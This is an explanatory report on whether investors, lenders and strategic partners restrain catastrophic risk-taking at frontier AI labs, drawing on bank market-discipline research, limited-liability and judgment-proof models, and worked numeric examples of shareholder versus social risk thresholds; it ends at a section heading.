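# Do investors and strategic partners restrain catastrophic risk-taking by frontier AI labs?

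## What would it mean for investors to discipline a lab's catastrophic risk?

Market discipline means that investors penalize a firm for taking risks, which leads it to take less risk. Shareholders can sell their shares and drive the price down, lenders can charge more interest or refuse to renew a loan, and owners with enough votes can replace the managers. Economists developed the idea mostly for banks. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which national regulators agree on common standards for banks, named it one of three pillars for future regulation.

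In principle, the idea also applies to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some need outside money on a scale few companies ever have. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, the share sale raised about $93.5 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of stock alongside it, according to Anthropic (2026). Investors who supply such sums could attach conditions. It is much less clear whether they want to, or whether the labs would have to accept them.

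Catastrophic risk is a tail risk, meaning a small probability of a very large loss. An AI system could cause a catastrophe by, for instance, helping someone make a biological weapon or acting in ways its developers can no longer control. When a bank fails, its investors are among the first to lose, but an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never invested in the lab.

### Monitoring and influence

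*Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2000) splits market discipline into monitoring and influence, because investors may know that a company is in trouble and still be unable to change what its managers do. Monitoring means that investors accurately understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly reflect them in the prices of its shares and bonds. Influence means that managers respond to those price changes by fixing the problem. Investors in a lab would be monitoring it if its share price, or the terms of its funding rounds or loans, reflected its risk. They would be influencing it if managers changed course because of those prices or terms, or because of investors' votes. Terms have to count as well as prices because some labs have no traded shares.

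According to Bliss and Flannery, investors can discipline a company only if there is public information worth gathering, investors keep gathering it, prices reflect their conclusions, and managers act in the investors' interest. Labs seem to fall short on the first condition, since outsiders see little of what a company learns from testing an unreleased model.

Investors can monitor a company's risks well and still fail to influence its behavior. Bliss and Flannery took it as well established that investors can judge a bank's condition, but found so little sign of influence that they called it "more a matter of faith than of empirical evidence". At a lab, the equivalent would be a share price that drops on bad safety news while founders with voting control and plenty of cash carry on. This is plausible, since by the count of the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic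 still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised even before it went public. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, so its independence from investors may not last.

Investors can also have influence without monitoring, and for catastrophic risk this may be the worse failure. Those who have power over managers but can't see the risk of catastrophe will push for what they can see, which is mostly revenue. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A condition like that gives a backer leverage without making the lab any safer.

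Investors can force a change in an emergency. Bliss and Flannery cite Penn Central, an American railroad that had to file for bankruptcy after lenders refused to renew its short-term debt. People who want more market discipline for banks usually hope for milder and earlier pressure. Timing matters even more with labs, because discipline that comes after a disaster can't prevent it.

Bliss and Flannery also describe discipline as asymmetric, in that a falling price means investors want managers to change something, while a rising price need not mean that. This seems too simple for a frontier lab, because investors' enthusiasm can also affect what it builds. A lab that keeps selling new shares gets more money for each one when its valuation rises, and it can spend that money on a larger model.

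### The risks investors already fear

Investors in AI face ordinary risks, such as a rival releasing a better model, copyright holders suing, or a borrower failing to repay. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that the cloud companies it depends on might favor their other customers, including rival labs. Investors would bear the losses in all these cases, which is enough to explain why they pay attention to these risks.

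Harm to the public is different, and a formula in Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, helps to show why. They write the value of an investment, adjusted for risk, as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely the possible returns scatter around that average), and λ is how much the investor dislikes the scatter. Take a lab whose shares swing so much that σ is 50 percent a year. Now add a 1-in-1,000 chance, each year, of a catastrophe that wipes out the shares. The expected return falls by about a tenth of a percentage point, and σ rises from 50 percent to about 50.1. Hardly any investor would notice. And the formula has no term for the people the catastrophe kills. As Tomei and colleagues point out, E(X) covers private returns and leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately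 puts it in. They add that λ runs low during AI hype cycles, which shrinks the penalty for risk further.

The difference between the two kinds of risk makes the evidence hard to interpret. If a company's shares fall after an AI accident, the sellers may be thinking of fines and lost customers rather than catastrophe. Fear of lawsuits could still make a lab more careful in ways that happen to lower the tail risk. But it would do most to prevent accidents that are frequent and easy to trace, which may have little to do with the rare event that matters most.

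### Who funds the labs, and what they want

Founders and staff own shares, but they have jobs and reputations at stake too, and they often believe in the mission. In some labs they also control the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, hold 50.1 percent of the general vote through a single special share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Venture funds buy early stakes in many young companies and count on a few enormous successes to cover the failures. They need growth and can lose only what they invest. Sovereign funds invest a state's money, usually with more patience, and may want data centers or influence for their country as well as a return. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank joined the first $11 billion of OpenAI's latest round. The round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.5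 trillion the company first sought, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

Public shareholders want a return that at least keeps up with the market. Many invest through funds that own shares in nearly every large company, so a catastrophe would also hurt their other holdings. That might make them more careful than a venture fund, if they considered this risk and had the votes to act on it.

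Strategic partners are investors that also sell to the lab or distribute its products. Amazon and Google own large non-voting stakes in Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell its models for a fee and compete with it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. These partners earn more as the lab grows. The fixed commitments also make it expensive for the lab to slow down, whatever its partners think about safety.

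Lenders get only their interest and their money back, however well a lab does, which ought to make them the most cautious group. Bliss and Flannery found that at 107 American bank holding companies (firms that own banks), share and bond returns moved in opposite directions in 35 percent of company-quarters, so news that is good for shareholders can be bad for lenders. In AI, a lender can have other roles too. According to Rijo, the chip designer Broadcom lends to Anthropic through $42 billion of notes that cover chip rent, with 9 percent interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and paid the last $10 billion with money from bonds it had sold in September, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网, in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The buyers of those bonds bear some of OpenAI's risk without having a contract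 with OpenAI.

OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company (金融界, *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元*, 2026), while a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The Foundation's stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, in the same week that SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, was due to list (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026). By September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had ruled out going public that year.

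| Lab | Who controls it | Main owners and funders | Can the public buy shares? (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025 and probably less since, as new investors came in; SoftBank, about 13% by 每经网's figure; MGX; staff | No, only through listed part-owners such as Microsoft and SoftBank |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with a trust that elects most of the board | Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4%, by Lichtenberg's figures, both non-voting; other chip and cloud companies; public shareholders; Broadcom as lender | Yes, on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 |
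| xAI | SpaceX, under Elon Musk | SpaceX and its investors | Only through SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet's own profits, shareholders and lenders | Only through Alphabet |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Meta's advertising profits, shareholders and lenders | Yes, as part of the whole company |

Anthropic is the only frontier lab whose share price mostly reflects the value of the lab itself. An investor who thinks Google DeepMind is reckless can sell Alphabet shares, but Alphabet's price also moves with search advertising and cloud sales, so its managers would struggle to distinguish that complaint from others. OpenAI has no daily share price, only a valuation each time it raises money.

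### Three answers

Some people expect investors to restrain labs out of self-interest. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were together worth more than $300 billion at the offer price, and a disaster serious enough to close the company would wipe them out. Tomei and colleagues describe the most developed mechanisms for this kind of restraint: insurance, auditing, procurement rules and investors' due diligence. Each can turn AI risk into a financial risk that somebody has to manage. As an example, they cite owners of commercial buildings who replaced roofs and made other repairs when insurers raised their premiums. However, they do not claim that market forces alone would protect society.

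Others hold that investors reward speed. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 essay from a training program for AI safety researchers, says the common explanation of the race between labs is that executives know the dangers but investors would make them put profit first. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing fits this view. He finds that it barely mentions existential risk, and that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Such a filing is fair evidence of what a company thinks its investors want to hear, but weaker evidence of what they would do if the company slowed down.

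Altman's reason for staying private is weak evidence for the same conclusion. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying that, with so much safety work ahead, he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company". Presumably he expects public shareholders to be less patient, but an executive with other reasons to wait might have given the same explanation.

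The third answer is that investors could restrain risk, but only if law or contract made them pay for harm to outsiders. People who hold this view can agree that money now pushes labs forward. They attribute this to the gap in E(X), where investors ignore harm to outsiders because they don't pay for it. If liability, compulsory insurance or loan conditions made them pay, they argue, the same self-interest would work for the public.

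The 2024 essay casts doubt on an assumption all three share, that investors can influence a lab at all. Its example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose backers did not stop the decisions that bankrupted it. Profit-seeking firms may win out on average over many years, but that gives an investor little say over whether a lab trains a particular model next month. If investors are this weak, the race has other causes, such as the founders' own ambitions, and making investors liable would achieve less than its supporters hope.

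### What would tell the answers apart

Because the answers predict different things, evidence can in principle separate them. The most useful observations would be these:

1. How prices and funding terms move when a lab holds back. If a lab postpones a model on safety grounds and its shares rise against the market, or its next round closes on better terms, investors value caution. A fall suggests that they want speed. No movement could mean that investors are not watching, or just that they had guessed already.
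2. How prices move on news that makes a catastrophe more likely but costs the lab nothing soon. An accident that brings lawsuits would move the price whichever answer is right. Evidence of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, with no victims and no fines, is a much better test of whether anyone is pricing the tail.
3. What the contracts ask for. Money that depends on outside safety tests would support the first answer, and money that depends on revenue supports the second.
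4. Whether managers did something they would not have done anyway. A cautious founder with cautious investors proves nothing about influence. A founder who gives way on a risky project after a large backer threatens to withhold money would prove a good deal.
5. Whether lenders, who have no upside, ask for more safety than shareholders do. If even they ignore catastrophe, the trouble probably goes deeper than a taste for growth.
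6. What happened in other industries when the law made owners or lenders answer for harm to outsiders. If firms there became safer, the third answer gains support. If owners moved the dangerous work into companies with nothing to lose, it loses some.

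## Why might shareholders accept more catastrophic risk than society would?

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, while their possible gain has no ceiling. Most theories that predict reckless owners start from this rule. Economists first developed the theory for companies with debt, and it needs some adjusting to fit a company whose mistakes could kill strangers.

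### Shares as an option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price on a later date. If the thing ends up worth more than the fixed price, the holder buys it and keeps the difference. Otherwise the holder doesn't buy it and loses only what the option cost.

The economist Robert Merton's *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974) values company debt by treating shares as a call option on the whole company, an approach he later explained in plain words to Mitchell (2004) in *Model Mind*. In effect, shareholders can buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt. If the company's assets are worth V when a debt of D falls due, shareholders get V − D when that is positive and zero when it isn't, and lenders get the rest.

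An option is worth more when the future is more uncertain, because its holder profits from good outcomes and can let the option expire after bad ones. Jensen and Meckling (1976) used this reasoning to explain why the owners of an indebted company may prefer a gamble that is worse on average than a safe project. They compared the owners' position to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake.

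Take a company that owes its lenders 80. A safe project would leave it with assets of 100, which means 20 for shareholders and 80 for lenders. A gamble would leave it with either 140 or 50, at equal odds. The gamble averages 95, so the company as a whole is worse off by 5. But shareholders now expect 30, half of the 60 left over if the gamble succeeds, and lenders expect only 65. In Jensen and Meckling's notation,

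S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

where S is the value of the shares, B the value of the debt and V the value of the whole company, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the gamble. Here that is 10 = 15 − 5. Shareholders take 15 from the lenders, waste 5 of it and keep 10. Economists call this risk-shifting.

Lenders who expect this will pay only 65 for the debt, so the owners bear the loss. That gives owners a reason to accept covenants, the conditions in a loan that limit what the borrower may do. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could fully solve the problem, because the covenants would have to cover most of what the company does.

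Jensen and Meckling observe that limited liability only moves risk from shareholders to creditors, who collect a higher interest rate for bearing it. The people an AI catastrophe would hurt get no such compensation. They have lent the lab nothing, so they can't charge it more when it takes more risk or refuse to renew a loan.

### Harm larger than the company

The prospect of paying for harm in court should make a lab's owners more careful, but only up to the amount the lab can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a party "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident exactly as if it would cost $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can forfeit only the $100 million.

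In the model behind these examples, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, h is the harm, and y is the injurer's assets. Society wants to minimize x + p(x)·h, but a risk-neutral injurer minimizes x + p(x)·y. A company whose assets are a hundredth of the harm therefore takes only the precautions that would be best for society if the harm were a hundred times smaller. If its assets are low enough, it takes no precautions.

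The liability rule also affects whether a company takes precautions. Under strict liability an injurer pays whenever it causes harm, and under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose precautions costing 4,000 would halve a 10 percent chance of 100,000 in harm. They save 5,000 on average, so they are worth taking. But an injurer can pay no more than it owns. Under strict liability the precautions cut its expected payment by 5 percent of its assets, so it takes them only if it owns more than 80,000. Under negligence they remove the expected payment altogether, so it takes them if it owns more than 40,000. This favors negligence rules, but a court would have to decide what due care means for a new kind of model, and it might well decide badly.

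Frontier labs may be small compared with the worst harm they could do. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. At its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could on paper cover the damage from Katrina but only about a thirteenth of the cost of the pandemic. In practice it could pay much less, since its value would collapse after such a disaster. There is some evidence that companies do behave as Shavell predicted. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that empirical studies of environmental liability find strong signs of the judgment-proof effect, in large firms as well as individuals.

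### A careful lab and a fast lab

Suppose a lab can be careful or fast. If it is careful, it is worth 170 for certain. If it is fast, it is worth 200, except that with probability p it causes harm of 5,000 to outsiders and ends up worth nothing. Shareholders who go by averages prefer care when

170 > (1 − p) × 200, which means p > 30/200 = 15%

Society counts the harm as well, so it prefers care when

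170 > (1 − p) × 200 − p × 5,000, which means p > 30/5,200 ≈ 0.58%

When the probability p that moving fast causes a catastrophe is between 0.58 and 15 percent, shareholders prefer speed even though society would prefer care. At p = 5 percent, speed gives shareholders an average gain of 20 and outsiders an average loss of 250.

For any harm H, society's threshold is 30/(200 + H). The shareholders' threshold doesn't contain H at all.

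| Harm to outsiders | Shareholders prefer care above | Society prefers care above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 200 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 2.5% |
| 2,560 | 15% | 1.1% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 0.58% |
| 50,000 | 15% | 0.06% |

The row for 2,560 is the pandemic: if 200 stands for OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, then $16 trillion comes to 2,560.

The 15 percent threshold assumes that a disaster always destroys the lab, so it may understate the risk shareholders would accept. If the lab had an even chance of surviving, the threshold would be 30 percent, and if a disaster had less than a 15 percent chance of destroying the lab, shareholders would never prefer care. A lab could well survive when nobody can prove whose model was responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Debt also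 raises the threshold. If the lab owes 100, care leaves shareholders with 70 and speed leaves them with 100 when it works, so they prefer care only when the risk of disaster is above 30 percent.

The example also understates the case for speed, because outsiders may gain from it. A fast lab might bring forward medicines whose value its owners never capture. If outsiders gained 100 from speed whenever no disaster happened, society's threshold would rise to about 2.5 percent, and it would match the shareholders' threshold only if outsiders gained roughly 880. People who think AI's benefits are that large relative to its possible harms can reasonably reject the claim that shareholders take too much risk.

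### Something to lose

A company that expects large profits for years has more to lose by failing. Economists call the present value of those profits franchise value. Suppose the lab also has products that will earn a further 800 whether it is careful or fast, and that a disaster would end those too. Speed still adds only 30, but shareholders now risk 1,000 to get it, so they prefer care once p exceeds 3 percent. This effect should be strong at frontier labs, since most of a trillion-dollar valuation consists of expected future profits. But the further earnings would have to be 5,000 instead of 800, as much as the harm itself, to lower the shareholders' threshold to 0.58 percent.

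The classic evidence comes from American banks, which the law shielded from competition for decades, for example by limiting where they could open branches. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) argued that growing competition made bank charters less valuable, and that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first). An earlier version (Keeley, 1988) tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) studied more than 100 such companies from 1986 to 1994. It estimated franchise value, another term for charter value, by comparing a bank's market value with the cost of rebuilding it, and measured risk by weekly swings in the bank's share price. Banks with more franchise value were safer. They made about as many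 risky loans as other banks but diversified their lending better and held more capital.

Later data support the theory much less. *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) found that at American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, higher franchise value predicted less capital and higher insolvency risk. Part of that value came from government guarantees, so some banks may have looked valuable because investors expected the government to rescue them. *Charter value, risk-taking and systemic risk in banking* (Tarazi, Rugemintwari and Bakkar, 2020) found that before the 2008 crisis more valuable banks took more risk, mostly when they were very large or growing fast, and that the relationship reversed afterwards.

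*Franchise Value and Risk-Taking in Modern Banks* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2014) argues that a valuable franchise lets a company borrow more, and so gamble on a larger scale. This could explain why some companies that seemed to have every reason for caution took large risks, such as the insurer AIG, which had a top credit rating before the financial crisis and lost over $100 billion in 2008. Suppose a bank's ordinary business is worth 10, and it can take a gamble that earns 1 percent in good times and loses everything one time in 100. The gamble loses money on average, and on a small scale the owners would bear the losses, so they avoid it. Once the bank can borrow a little over 10 to put into the gamble, the owners come out ahead on average, because the most they can lose is still 10 while their gain keeps growing with the size of the bet.

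Frontier labs look more like those fast-growing banks than like the sheltered banks whose decline Keeley studied. A high valuation gives a lab more to lose, but it also helps the lab raise money for a bigger model. Franchise value therefore seems likely to make a lab more careful about any given project, but not necessarily to keep its projects small.

### Customers, founders and the investor's own life

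Customers can leave a lab over failures far smaller than a catastrophe, so damage to its reputation may make speed less profitable even if no catastrophe happens. Suppose the fast lab's shortcuts cause enough ordinary accidents to lose it 20 in business. It is then worth 180, and shareholders prefer care when p is above 5.6 percent. If the accidents cost 30, they prefer care at any p, so the lab has a commercial reason to be careful even if nobody considers catastrophe. Reputation restrains catastrophic risk only if the shortcuts that cause frequent small failures also cause the rare large one. A lab could make its models dependable for office work while rushing its tests of whether they help people make biological weapons, and most customers wouldn't notice.

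Founders and long-serving staff often have most of their wealth in one company, so a total loss hurts them more than it hurts an investor with many holdings. A founder who owns the whole lab, has 10 in other savings, and values each doubling of wealth equally prefers care once p passes about 5 percent. That is a third of the ordinary shareholder's threshold, but still almost nine times society's. The effect weakens as founders and staff sell shares and diversify.

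Founders also want things other than money. Jensen and Meckling argue that managers with enough power will pursue their own preferences at the other owners' expense. Some founders want to spend more on safety than shareholders would choose, and others want the fame of building the most powerful system first. The theory doesn't predict which preference will win, but it implies that founders' preferences matter most in a lab like Anthropic, where the co-founders hold a majority of the general vote.

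An investor might also die in the disaster, and this could be the strongest restraint. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent. Suppose an investor has $1 million in the careful lab, would gain about $176,000 if it went fast, and values staying alive at $10 million. If the disaster would certainly kill this investor, care is the better choice when the chance of disaster is above 1.6 percent. For someone with $100 million in the lab who also values survival at $10 million, the threshold climbs back to almost 14 percent. It is also almost 14 percent for the smaller investor if the disaster kills one person in 100 instead of everyone. So this fear restrains people with modest stakes who expect extinction, and they are seldom the people who fund labs. Funds that own shares across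 the whole economy are a separate case, since a disaster would also hurt their other holdings.

### If a rival will take the risk anyway

In the cases so far, holding back removed the danger. Now suppose that a rival is running the same risk, that its disaster would ruin every lab, and that a second fast lab adds nothing to the chance of disaster. The disaster then has probability p whatever the first lab does. Its shareholders compare (1 − p) × 170 from holding back with (1 − p) × 200 from going fast, so they prefer speed at every p below 1. Franchise value, the founder's concentrated wealth and the investor's fear of dying don't change this, because the disaster is equally likely either way. Society gains nothing from the lab's caution either.

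That is the extreme case, and two labs in a hurry are probably more dangerous than one. Let r be the share of the lab's risk that would exist even if it held back. A careful lab then escapes disaster with probability 1 − rp, and its shareholders prefer care when

(1 − rp) × 170 > (1 − p) × 200, which means p > 30/(200 − 170r)

The shareholders' threshold is about 26 percent when r is one half and about 54 percent when r is 85 percent. Society's threshold is 30/(5,200 − 5,170r). It rises proportionally faster with r, but from a far lower base, so it is only about 3.7 percent when r is 85 percent.

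Much of the argument about racing is therefore about r, and people who run labs have an interest in thinking it is close to 1. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as saying that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they were coming with or without him, so "you can either be a spectator or a participant". Musk may be right about his own situation, but if every lab reasons this way, each takes the others' speed as evidence that caution is pointless, and r is high partly because everybody believes it is.

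A race also makes caution more expensive. Friedman lists the likely rewards for being first, among them market share and easier access to capital. If customers leave the careful lab for its rival, the careful lab might be worth 100 instead of 170, and its shareholders would then prefer caution only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 50 percent. The missing 70 isn't a loss to society, because the rival earns it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, describes the same mismatch, in which a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors while the benefits go to everyone.

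A fund that refuses to join a lab's next funding round changes little if another fund takes its place. Even if the lab runs short of money, another lab may do the same work. An investor with large stakes in both labs would have more reason to want both to slow down, because it would lose little when customers switched between them.

### Do venture funds want risk?

Venture funds depend on a few large wins, but holding many bets doesn't make them like risk for its own sake. Compare 100 companies that will each certainly return 2 with 100 that each have a one-in-ten chance of returning 20. Both portfolios average 200, and if the bets are independent, the second will usually return between 140 and 260. A fund would be close to indifferent between them. Spreading its money therefore frees the fund from a founder's fear of losing everything and leaves it near 15 percent, but doesn't make it prefer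 gambles that are worse on average.

Fund managers' pay can give them a taste for risk. They typically keep about a fifth of the fund's profits and bear little of its losses, so their pay works like a call option on the fund. Suppose a fund's only holding is the lab. If the lab is careful, the fund makes a profit of 20 and the manager gets 4. If the lab moves fast, the fund makes 50 and the manager gets 10, unless there is a disaster, in which case the manager gets nothing. The manager's expected pay is higher with speed until the probability of disaster exceeds 60 percent.

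That figure depends heavily on the fund's other results and on the price it paid. The manager's threshold falls back to 15 percent if profits elsewhere are large enough to cover the loss of the 150, or if the fund bought its shares years ago for almost nothing. On this reasoning, the managers most willing to gamble would be those who bought recently at a high price and have few other successes, not the early backers people usually have in mind when they blame venture capital.

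Unlike most failures in a fund's portfolio, an AI catastrophe might also bring down the fund's other companies. If those companies are worth 800 and would fail with the lab, perhaps because they build on its models, the fund has the same reason to be careful as a lab with 800 in franchise value, and the fund's threshold is 3 percent.

Venture funds probably have their greatest effect when they choose whom to back. A fund that expects most of its investments to fail needs each one to have some chance of returning many times its cost, so it selects founders who seek enormous returns over those who offer a safe, modest profit. Seeking enormous returns isn't the same as accepting a risk of catastrophe, but in frontier AI both tend to mean building more capable models sooner.

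## Did investors in banks see and restrain risk before 2008?

Banks offer the best real-world test of the theory. They run on borrowed money, which gives shareholders a reason to gamble and lenders a reason to stop them, and economists have decades of data on each bank's risk and the prices of its shares and bonds. Yet before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many large banks took risks that led to ruinous losses, and the American government had to support the financial sector on an unprecedented scale.

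Investors may have failed to prevent this because they didn't see the risk, because they saw it but expected the government to cover their losses, or because they wanted it, as the option theory of shares predicts for shareholders. These failures need different remedies. Publishing more about a bank's loans would help investors who couldn't see the danger, but it would do little to make bondholders more cautious if they expected a rescue, and shareholders who wanted risk could use the information to press for more.

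The failures should also produce different patterns in the data. Investors who miss a risk don't charge for it, so in the long run they earn poor returns. Investors who count on a rescue ignore risk mainly at the banks they expect the government to save. If shareholders want risk, banks should take more of it where shareholders have more power.

### Bondholders and the hope of rescue

Much of the research on lenders concerns subordinated debt, bonds that a failed bank repays only after repaying its depositors and ordinary creditors. Holders of these bonds are among the first to lose money when a bank fails, so they have a strong reason to monitor its risk. Researchers test whether they do by comparing each bond's credit spread, the extra interest it pays over a safe government bond, with measures of the bank's risk such as bad loans and low capital.

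Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, compared yield spreads with bank risk for 422 bonds from 83 American banking organizations between 1983 and 1991. In the early years they found almost no link between the two. The government had rescued Continental Illinois in 1984 by putting $1 billion into the bank's parent company, which also helped the parent's bondholders, and a senior regulator had then named 11 banks as too big to fail. By the late 1980s regulators had ways to save an insured bank without saving its parent's creditors, and a 1991 law required them to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failure. Spreads began to follow risk as rescues became less likely.

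Flannery and Sorescu's findings are good evidence that bondholders could tell a risky bank from a safe one, and that expected rescues had removed their reason to do so. Flannery and Sorescu cautioned that the findings didn't show investors could control banks.

*Too Big to Fail after All These Years* (Morgan and Stiroh, 2005) found that rating agencies scored new bonds from the 11 banks named as too big to fail about one notch higher than before, relative to other banks' bonds. The link between those bonds' ratings and their spreads also weakened and stayed weaker through the 1990s. Morgan and Stiroh concluded that investors still expected these banks to be rescued, despite the 1991 law.

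Covitz, Hancock and Kwast (2004) argue in *A Reconsideration of the Risk Sensitivity of U.S. Banking Organization Subordinated Debt* that bondholders had cared about risk all along. A bank that would have to pay a high spread may decide not to sell bonds. The spreads researchers observe then come mostly from safer banks, which makes investors look less sensitive to risk than they are. Covitz and colleagues modeled which of the 50 largest bank holding companies chose to issue debt, and accounted for that choice when estimating spreads. They found that spreads reflected risk in every period from 1985 to 2002, including the years when earlier researchers had found no link.

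If this is right, bondholders were exerting some discipline that did not show up in prices, because risky banks stayed out of the market. But a spread can rise with risk and still be too low. An investor who expects the government to cover half of any loss will still charge a riskier bank more, but only about half as much as the risk warrants.

Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016), in *The End of Market Discipline*, looked for that kind of discount. They call investors' expectation of a bailout an implicit guarantee because the government has not promised one. Their data cover bonds traded in the United States from 1990 to 2012, issued by more than 300 financial institutions and about 1,000 companies in other industries. They measured risk mainly by distance to default, which is the gap between the value of a company's assets and its debts, divided by how much the asset value tends to swing.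 A larger number means a safer company.

If investors charge for risk, spreads should fall when a company becomes safer. The table shows how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) spreads fell when distance to default improved by one standard deviation.

| | Mid-sized companies | Largest tenth of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | 105 | 21 |
| Other industries | 56 | 49 |

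Bondholders reacted to risk at the largest financial institutions only a fifth as strongly as at mid-sized ones. Other industries showed hardly any such gap, so size alone can't explain it. The largest institutions also paid about 32 basis points less to borrow than smaller ones, a saving of $32 million a year on $10 billion of bonds.

Large banks might differ from small ones in ways the data don't capture, so events that suddenly changed the odds of a rescue are a better test. Acharya and colleagues found that when the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, spreads rose more at large institutions than at small ones and became more sensitive to risk. They found the reverse after the rescue of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, in March 2008 and after the general support programs later that year. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (2017) used a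 different test, based on how risk, spreads and share returns move together, and also found that bailout expectations peaked after the government stepped in following Lehman's failure.

Based on these studies, expected rescue is the best-supported explanation for the behavior of the largest banks' bondholders. The studies are weaker evidence about the years before 2008, because their averages for 1990 to 2012 mix calm years with a period of actual bailouts. The pattern may not be permanent either, since Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022), using data to 2020, did not find the gap after 2012.

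Expected rescues also seem to have led banks to take more risk. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, which covers 781 banks in 90 countries, found that banks more likely to receive government support borrowed more and held riskier assets. It also found that banks took more risk when their competitors were more likely to receive support.

### Did managers respond?

Investors' opinions restrain a bank only if its managers act on them. Bliss and Flannery tested whether managers did so, using about 2,500 quarterly observations of 107 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1997. They used 18 measures of managers' actions, such as raising the dividend, selling new shares, hiring staff or relying more on uninsured borrowing.

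The first step tested whether the bank's share and bond returns over the previous three quarters helped predict each action, allowing for the bank's finances. The second tested whether investors welcomed the action, by measuring how prices moved when managers did something the first step hadn't predicted. For example, if managers cut the dividend after the share price falls and the price then rises, shareholders wanted the cut. If the price falls again, managers reacted to the market but did the opposite of what shareholders hoped for.

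Past returns helped predict 12 of the 18 actions, but share prices responded clearly to only three or four of them, depending on the method, and bond prices to only one. A looser test counted how often the signs of the effects agreed. In the clear cases, managers moved in the direction shareholders wanted 8 times and in the opposite direction 4 times. For bondholders the count was 8 to 7, about what one would expect if managers were ignoring them.

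Bliss and Flannery point out that their method can't detect when a manager drops a risky plan because investors would dislike it, so it probably understates investors' influence. They still advised bank supervisors not to rely on investors to limit risk.

Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, in *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies*, find that managers do respond to warnings from the stock market. They count a bank as warned when its share price swings much more than those of the best-performing similar banks, or when its valuation is below the average for similar banks. After a warning, managers changed their long-term targets for the main features of the business and how fast they moved toward them. This result may be compatible with the previous one, because a bank that changes course over several years could easily look unresponsive from one quarter to the next.

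However, if all banks take on more risk together, none stands out, and a warning that depends on comparing similar banks reaches no manager. This kind of discipline might restrain a bank that is riskier than its peers but do nothing about an industry-wide boom, which was the problem before 2008.

### What shareholders knew and wanted

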